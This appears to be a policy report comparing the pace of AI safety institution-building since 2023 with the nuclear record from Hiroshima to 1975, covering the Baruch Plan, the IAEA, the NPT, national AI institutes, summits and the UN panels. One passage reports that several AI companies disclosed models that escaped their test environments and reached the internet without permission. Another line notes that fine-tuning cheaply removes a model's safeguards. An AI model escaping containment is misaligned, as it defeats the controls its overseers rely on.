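# How fast AI safety institutions have been built since 2023, compared with the nuclear record

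## What is being compared, and why anyone compares it

Since 2023, governments have founded public bodies to study and test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and have begun to write laws for the companies that build it. Many people judge this effort by comparing it with nuclear governance. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb in August 1945, and states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) twelve years later. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and the British government founded the first AI safety institute within a year. Does the shorter gap show that AI governance is quick?

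Commentators differ on the pace of AI regulation. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, recalled that nuclear regulation was slow to develop and suggested that AI regulation need not take decades if governments go about it properly. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, wrote that the technology was outpacing attempts to regulate it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, relayed a New York Times report to the same effect and described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

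The comparison between the two gaps is less conclusive than it seems, because it depends on which nuclear institution is counted. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international control of atomic energy. If the nuclear gap is measured to that commission rather than to the IAEA, it is shorter than the AI gap.

### What an institution does

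In this report, an institution is a public body or a standing arrangement between governments that does at least one of four jobs: studying a technology and its risks, testing particular plants or products, making rules, or enforcing them. Enforcement requires binding authority, the legal power to compel information, inspect, license, halt operations or impose fines. Institutions differ widely in how many of these jobs they do, and a founding date doesn't show which ones.

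Even the IAEA, the usual example of a strong institution, has real power to inspect but little power to punish. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), its inspectors check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 countries. If the board believes a state is breaking its agreements, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council decides on any sanctions, and member states have to carry them out.

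An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its job differs from the IAEA's, and creating one takes much less agreement. Eighty-one nations approved the IAEA's statute, by RSIS's count, whereas the British government could found its institute alone.

### Fissile material and computing clusters

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so whoever controls access to these materials controls who can build one. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe two ways to get them, which are enriching uranium in centrifuges and reprocessing spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both require industrial plants that few states have ever had. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that the materials also give off distinctive signatures that let inspectors detect even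 tiny traces.

Frontier AI also has a physical bottleneck, but only during training, when a large cluster of specialised chips processes enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Few organisations own enough chips for this. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary computing power. The trained model, however, is a file that people can copy, and once a company has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on their own data. An AI inspector can therefore count chips before and during training but has very little to count afterwards, whereas a nuclear inspector can keep accounting for the material for as long as it exists.

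### Who compares AI with the bomb

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others and is now "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*). Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article also cites Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the director of the CIA as making the comparison. Rinaldi's *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* (November 2026) opens with the governor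 of Illinois, JB Pritzker, who puts the danger of AI at the level of nuclear weapons.

These speakers use the comparison for different purposes. Pritzker uses it as a warning. The US energy secretary, whom Gibbons quotes, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" and meant it as a call to win. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, find the comparison encouraging because people have governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and so can do it again. Only this hopeful use naturally raises the question of pace, because it treats the nuclear institutions as an achievement that AI governance might match.

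*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, surveys scholarly uses of the comparison. It covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for insight. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, then followed up their reference lists. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendation for AI, or argue for extending existing treaties to military AI. Because she selected works for their use of the nuclear case, the survey can't show what share of all writing on AI governance uses it. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law instead.

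She sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **Early development.** These studies go back to the years after the discovery of fission in 1938, when scientists tried to keep their results secret and then, after the war, to put the atom under international control. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal that the Soviet Union rejected, gets much of the attention.
- **International security.** Here authors adapt ideas about deterrence and arms races. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", imagines rival powers held back by the threat of attacks on each other's AI infrastructure.
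- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model in this group and a frequent target of criticism.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This fairly new strand looks at nuclear power plants, and in particular at the principle that an operator must show in advance that its risks stay below a set threshold.

In discussing the four, several authors worry that AI will develop faster than institutions can respond, but the speed of institution-building is not itself one of the four.

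Hatz's central finding is that many uses of the analogy do not need the two technologies to be much alike. Authors borrow terms from nuclear strategy, draw warnings from failed policies, and cite the radical plans of 1946 to show that such plans can get a hearing. Someone who works out why IAEA-style inspection would fail on software also learns something about AI. This defence is a little too easy, because if similarities and differences both count as lessons, it is hard to say what would show the analogy to be useless. Hatz is more convincing on particular cases. One author she reviews traces the failure of the Baruch Plan to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in an American lead, and infers that AI proposals with the same flaw will be refused too. That inference depends on how rival states behave and hardly at all on physics.

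### The case that the technologies are too unlike

Horowitz and Kahn make a serious argument against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons is essentially an export cartel. Its members control nuclear materials, let some countries have them for energy and deny them to countries determined to build weapons. Such a cartel needs to control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they argue that AI has no such thing.

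Chips are AI's closest parallel to nuclear material, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single supplier, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms also raise performance. Their strongest objection is that controlling the best chips prevents little if models that anyone can download are only slightly behind the frontier and good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes.

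Horowitz and Kahn add two further differences. First, nuclear technology has one use that matters above all in world politics, while AI has uses in nearly every sector. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station can run without the steps that only a bomb-maker needs, but the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Second, the first crude bomb changes a country's standing at once, whereas the advantage from AI grows gradually as its performance improves. Horowitz and Kahn say a future superintelligence might be an exception, though they call the concept unproven.

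Afina and Lewis had made this case two years earlier in a piece for Chatham House, the London policy institute, with more weight on verification and fear. Inspectors can trace uranium but not software that people already use everywhere. The danger of nuclear weapons was also plain to everybody from August 1945, and fear of nuclear war drove governments towards the IAEA and the later treaties. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI and warned that moving too fast to control it could itself do harm. The evidence has shifted somewhat since then. The *Foreign Affairs* article in Minval Politika reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed models that got out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The article still argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, because these incidents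 have caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's experience.

These criticisms make a strong case against copying the IAEA for AI, and both pairs of critics would rather borrow from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The case against borrowing a single mechanism is weaker. It is still disputed whether inspectors could verify AI treaties as they do nuclear ones. Hatz cites one analysis of nuclear verification that concludes they might if they focused on chips, and another that cautions that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

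### What a comparison of speed assumes

We can compare how quickly institutions were built for AI and for nuclear weapons even if the two technologies are not alike, just as we can compare how long governments took to regulate railways and aircraft without assuming that trains are like planes. Differences between the technologies may explain a difference in pace, but they do not prevent us from measuring it.

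The comparison is fair only if governments had similar reason to act at each starting point, and a destroyed city is a very different signal from a popular chatbot. It also assumes that the institutions being compared do roughly similar work. Hatz repeats a caution from two of the historical studies that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can separate the effects of the technology from those of the period. For example, the twelve years it took to establish the IAEA include the worst early years of the Cold War. A difference in speed may therefore be real but reveal little about why one side was slower. It also doesn't show whether faster institutions make anyone safer.

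Within those limits, the answer depends on three choices: the start event, what one counts, and the unit of time.

The comparison counts the months from a start event to each institution. Hiroshima and ChatGPT are natural start events because they drew worldwide attention, but other choices change the result. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima and nineteen years after the discovery of fission. The start event for AI is just as open to choice. Backovsky and Bryson, writing for CIRSD, a Belgrade policy centre, observed in 2023 that people had organised movements, drafted laws and founded international organisations for AI over the previous decade. If those organisations count, some AI institutions are older than ChatGPT, and the interval from ChatGPT to the first of them is negative.

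The comparison also depends on whether one counts bodies or powers. A government can found a body by announcement, but the power to inspect or to stop something usually takes a law or a treaty, which may come years later or never. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that states built up their nuclear regulation piece by piece over some seventy years, and its author expects no sudden leap to strong controls on AI either. If one counts powers, neither nuclear nor AI regulation has a single founding date.

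Calendar years are the obvious unit for measuring delay, but they treat a year of slow technical change as equal to a year of fast change. The alternative is to use the doubling time, the period in which some chosen measure of the technology's capability doubles. Suppose a government needs twelve months to found an institute. If capability doubles once a year, the institute opens one doubling late. If it doubles every four months, the institute opens three doublings late and faces models eight times as capable, by that measure, as the ones that prompted its creation. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, raises a related difficulty about breakout time, which in nuclear affairs means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. He thinks the AI equivalent could conceivably be hours or minutes, though the most dangerous activities might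 take months or more, and he says nobody knows yet.

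## The nuclear record, from Hiroshima to 1975

Governments began building nuclear institutions soon after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. By the end of that year, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. UNAEC could only make recommendations. Its task was to propose ways to share basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from those that did not.

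According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet willingness to cooperate in Moscow surprised the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, but the Soviet Union's one condition was that the commission answer to the UN Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards Washington.

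### A plan for an international owner

Byrnes still needed a proposal for the new commission. In January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which passed the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, a public administrator who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. The consultants delivered *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March, less than ten weeks after Byrnes appointed the committee.

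The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work. Uranium goes through mostly the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to judge what the owners intended. The consultants proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the mines, refine the ore and run the plants that produce bomb material. Nobody else could lawfully do these things, so finding such a plant in national hands would be enough to prove a violation.

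States would keep their power stations and civilian research under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. It would spread its own plants across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. It would also do its own weapons research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

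Historians usually treat this report as an astonishingly radical document for a foreign ministry to sponsor. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They find that no other weapon of the 1940s attracted serious proposals of this kind. They attribute the report's reception to fear that the next war would destroy cities, a sense after 1945 that ordinary politics had failed, and the new prestige of the atomic scientists. They fault its technical details. Denaturing was speculative when the consultants relied on it, other scientists criticised it as soon as the report came out, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. The consultants also left open, probably on purpose, what would happen to the bombs the United States already had.

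### How the Baruch Plan would have worked

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States at UNAEC. Baruch did not want simply to present other people's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he added a system of punishment, which the consultants had deliberately left out. He presented the result to the commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the proposal as the first attempt by diplomats to set up worldwide control of a scientific discovery.

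The text of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and the report behind it give roughly this order of events:

1. States agree on a treaty and a charter, which fix the Authority's powers and the stages by which it acquires them.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings the supplies under its control.
3. It takes over the management of every plant that makes bomb material in dangerous quantities, owns what they produce, and licenses and inspects less dangerous work.
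4. It becomes the only body with the right to study atomic explosives. The United States hands over its knowledge stage by stage and, as a passage of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report on the Nuclear Museum site explains, explains how to build a bomb only at the last.
5. With the controls working and the penalties in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock as the treaty directs.

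Baruch wanted the treaty to list the offences, among them possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect an offender. He argued that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for a long debate over what to do. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the possible punishments included atomic attack.

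Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of these steps. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Measures to check compliance would follow, national laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Wu quotes a historian who thought this was not a plan at all, because Gromyko was vague about the form of control.

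### Why it failed

Technical doubts did not stop the plan for international control of atomic energy. In October 1946 UNAEC's scientific committee reported that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was impossible, although its Soviet member called the conclusion hypothetical because the information was incomplete. At the end of December ten of UNAEC's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places this vote in the Security Council, but Wu shows that it took place in UNAEC, which then sent the report to the Council. The vote settled little because the Soviet Union could block the report in the Council.

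Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. One was the order of the stages. In any transfer of control, whoever moves first gives something up before getting anything back. Under Baruch's scheme, the Soviet Union would have begun by revealing its uranium deposits while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey and lost almost nothing. Gromyko's order had the same defect in reverse, since the United States would have disarmed first and negotiated the checks later.

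Inspection raised a harder problem, which better drafting might not have solved. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and American generals would trust it only if foreign inspectors could look almost anywhere. Inspectors with that much access would also learn where to drop bombs. This was a practical worry in the late 1940s, when several senior American officers and well-known commentators argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own nuclear weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet leadership.

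It is also doubtful that either government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on principle. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

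Many American officials saw no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, and Truman believed him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientific advisers, had guessed four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Groves had won the argument largely because he controlled the secret information and could tell his opponents that they lacked it. If Truman had listened to Bush and Conant, he might have valued a deal more highly, but that would not have changed Stalin's position.

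American negotiators also made plenty of mistakes. Baruch made abolishing the veto his central demand, but critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, by war if necessary, whatever the voting rules were. Wu puts more of the blame on such mistakes, faulting the negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think agreement would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or rough military equality between the two powers. They probably have the better case, because they could draw on decades of later research into Stalin's aims, although they warn that historians still know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

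### The American commission

By the time UNAEC voted, the United States already had its own atomic institution. Congress had argued for ten months over who should run the programme. The first bill, introduced in October 1945, would have left the army with much of the control. Most of the project's rank-and-file scientists opposed it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Truman signed McMahon's version as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created a civilian US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947 with Lilienthal as its first chairman.

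Unlike the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned its country's bomb material and the plants that made it. Its five commissioners ran the programme until Congress abolished the agency in 1974.

The efforts to establish national and international control of atomic energy hindered each other. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on winning civilian control at home than on examining their government's plan for international control. Party divisions over the domestic bill also hardened attitudes towards international control. The new law imposed strict secrecy. Enacted within eight weeks of Baruch's offer to share atomic knowledge with a world authority, it barred the government from sharing much of that knowledge with Britain, its closest ally. Wu notes that it became illegal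 for the United States to honour the wartime agreements on atomic cooperation as the British understood them.

### Ten years with little to show

UNAEC carried on after the vote, though the Department of Energy says the Baruch Plan was a dead letter by early 1947. In March the Security Council sent UNAEC's first report back for more work. The Soviet Union offered twelve amendments, which the majority rejected, and UNAEC issued a second report in September. The Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, did not take it up. In May 1948 UNAEC reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to stop its work.

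That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but it had no power to carry the plan out. It insisted that the talks continue, then agreed to suspend them in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test. In January 1952 it dissolved UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

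Weapons development continued in the meantime. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb a month later. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at under 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Governments resumed building institutions mainly to support nuclear power. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He presented it as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich argues that it was also meant to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to turn public attention from its military uses to its peaceful ones.

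In August 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 law with a new Atomic Energy Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies under AEC licences and let the government share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. It is still the basic American nuclear law. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

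The new agency had much less power than Baruch's Authority, which would have owned the mines and run the dangerous plants. Under the IAEA's statute, states kept both, along with any bombs they had. The agency's staff were to help countries use nuclear energy and to apply safeguards, the accounting and inspection that detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Röhrlich remarks that governments adopted the nuclear instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. This helps explain why the Soviet Union could join the IAEA after refusing the Baruch Plan, since membership did not require it to open its bomb plants to inspectors.

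Atoms for Peace also made proliferation worse. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine Asterisk that American exports of civilian technology sped up the spread of the skills and facilities that a weapons programme needs. From the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued a bomb, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first.

### Treaties and a regulator

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and their leaders struggled to exchange messages fast enough to prevent it. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install the "hotline", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, which they have kept and modernised since. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China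 never signed it. The parties could still test underground, and did so for decades, so the treaty reduced fallout more than it slowed weapons development.

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud traces the forecast to a secret study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and West Germany. This fear gave Washington and Moscow a common interest they had lacked in 1946, which was to prevent more countries from becoming nuclear powers. A treaty against proliferation would also let them keep their own weapons. Serious negotiations began in 1965, and states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970.

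The NPT is an exchange between two groups of states. Those that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The others promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards, and could expect help with civilian nuclear power in return. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out, as did India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, several of which had active weapons programmes.

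Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons became stronger later, mostly because India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries then agreed on a list of items that they would sell only under safeguards, and suppliers began meeting to coordinate their rules. NPT membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by 1975 and is close to universal today. By Robichaud's count, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired the bomb since India's test, and South Africa gave it up.

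The two superpowers took longer to limit their own arsenals. On 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, restricted defences against missiles, on the theory that a side confident in its defences might be more willing to strike first. The foreword to Wu's study, dated August 1972, suggested that the end of the arms race might be in sight, but by Robichaud's figures, the two countries were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

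The last institution in the sequence is a domestic one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress voted to break up the AEC in October 1974, and the separate NRC started work on 19 January 1975. It took over the licensing and safety inspection of civilian plants and still does that job.

### The sequence in months

The table counts completed months from 6 August 1945. It dates treaties by signature and has a second row for the NPT's entry into force. It dates the IAEA by the day its statute took effect. Using the day the statute was approved would make the IAEA's figure nine months lower.

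| Date | Body or agreement | Stated purpose | Months since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 1946 | UNAEC | Propose international control of atomic energy | 5 |
| 16 March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Design a UN authority to own dangerous atomic activities | 7 |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch Plan | Offer that authority to the UN, with penalties and no veto | 10 |
| 1 August 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | Put the US atomic programme under civilian control | 11 |
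| 1 January 1947 | AEC takes over the Manhattan Project | Run the US programme | 16 |
| 30 August 1954 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Open nuclear power to private firms and foreign cooperation | 108 |
| 29 July 1957 | IAEA | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that it is not diverted to weapons | 143 |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline agreement | Let US and Soviet leaders communicate directly in a crisis | 214 |
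| 5 August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | End tests in the air, in space and under water | 215 |
| 1 July 1968 | NPT signed | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | 274 |
| 5 March 1970 | NPT in force | As above | 294 |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I interim agreement and ABM Treaty | Cap long-range missile launchers and missile defences | 321 |
| 19 January 1975 | NRC | Regulate the safety of civilian nuclear plants | 353 |

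The first five entries fall within seventeen months of Hiroshima. Two of them, the American Atomic Energy Act and the AEC it created, gave officials binding authority. The three international entries were a commission that could only make recommendations, a report and a proposal. The next international entry comes ten and a half years after January 1947. Governments then signed five agreements between 1963 and 1972, the second of them one day short of eighteen years after Hiroshima.

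UNAEC's delegates met for almost three years of the long gap, wrote two more reports and had majority support throughout. But they lacked the consent of the Soviet Union, the only other country that was about to have the bomb.

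## AI institutes, summits and international talks, 2023 to 2026

The first AI institutions were national and needed no foreign consent. Britain went first, announcing a taskforce on the most capable models in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to run it, and in September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It hired researchers from universities and AI companies so that the state could test models itself. On 2 November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute.

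Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, had announced an American institute in London the day before. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, traces it to an executive order that President Biden signed that week. The Commerce Department placed the institute in its standards agency, NIST, but did not name its leadership until February 2024 or publish its plans for testing models until May. The American institute therefore had no team when it was founded, while the British one opened a day later with a working team. The American institute also had no basis in statute. In November 2024 Congress was still trying to provide one in case Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, cancelled Biden's order. Trump did cancel the order, but his administration kept the institute under a new name.

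### Institutes inside older organisations

Other governments mostly gave the job to organisations they already had. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. In May, Singapore assigned the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada launched an institute on 12 November 2024, and South Korea opened one inside a state electronics laboratory on 27 November. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres. France announced one a day later, assembled from four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity.

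Australia did not announce an institute until November 2025, and planned to open it in early 2026. On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed an agreement for their institutes to share findings on frontier models and perhaps exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

Governments set up these national institutes quickly partly because they used existing organisations, but none of the institutes began with binding authority. They could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

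The European Commission instead set up an AI Office in January 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, so the office could expect enforcement powers from the start. China has no exact equivalent of a government institute, but in February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart.

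In May 2024 ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to link their institutes. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. MeriTalk lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them (Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea) had not yet opened an institute.

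In San Francisco, the members announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, and reported on their first joint test. They had tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material given to the model. The choice was cautious, because Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need privileged access, and none of the three topics was a dangerous capability. The test was more useful for learning whether institutes in different countries could run the same test than for learning about Llama's risks. The network still exists, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

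### From Bletchley to New Delhi

All 28 countries at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that countries should work together to understand the risks. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. The summit also led to a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report.

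Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, along with the statement of intent that led to the network of institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement promising to work out at what point a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies made their own safety promises in a separate document.

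France shifted the focus away from safety when it hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office copy, 2025), sets out six priorities, beginning with wider access to AI. One of the six mentions safety, in a list of desirable qualities that also includes openness and inclusiveness. The participants welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs.

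Digi24's *Zeci de țări au semnat, la Paris, acordul pentru o inteligență artificială* reports that 61 countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris agreement on artificial intelligence. The United States and Britain refused to sign. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, warned in Paris against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Their reasons were nearly opposite, so it would be wrong to count both refusals as votes against international rules.

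More than eighty countries signed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time they included the United States and Britain, as well as China. The signatories endorsed voluntary initiatives, mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said during the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no governing body, so signing it did not contradict that position.

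The number of signatory countries roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but the New Delhi signatories promised less about dangerous models than ministers had promised in Seoul. This trade-off is common in diplomacy, because a host who wants many signatures has to remove whatever the most reluctant government will not accept.

The summits also have no permanent secretariat, and each host sets its own agenda. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Geneva will host the next summit and the United Arab Emirates the one in 2028. The Geneva summit will be on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the safe, responsible use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the Swiss government also wants to create stable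 procedures for international dialogue.

### Two scientific panels

The governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, to lead a review of what researchers knew about the risks of advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full report, with advice from representatives nominated by thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts set out evidence and disagreements but recommended no policies.

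The United Nations took longer to create its own panel. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology, to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They settled the terms eleven months later, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts serving in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. The panel reports to the dialogue on the evidence but may not prescribe policy. Both cover only non-military AI.

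The Assembly appointed the forty experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. No other forum on AI safety has had such a wide membership.

At the UN, the scientists on the AI panel assess evidence, and the diplomats at the Global Dialogue exchange views. The Assembly has not yet asked either body, or anyone else, to propose a system of international control for frontier AI, as UNAEC was asked to do for atomic energy.

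### The General Assembly in autumn 2026

Several leaders asked for something closer to such a plan at the General Assembly in September 2026. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details for later. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reports.

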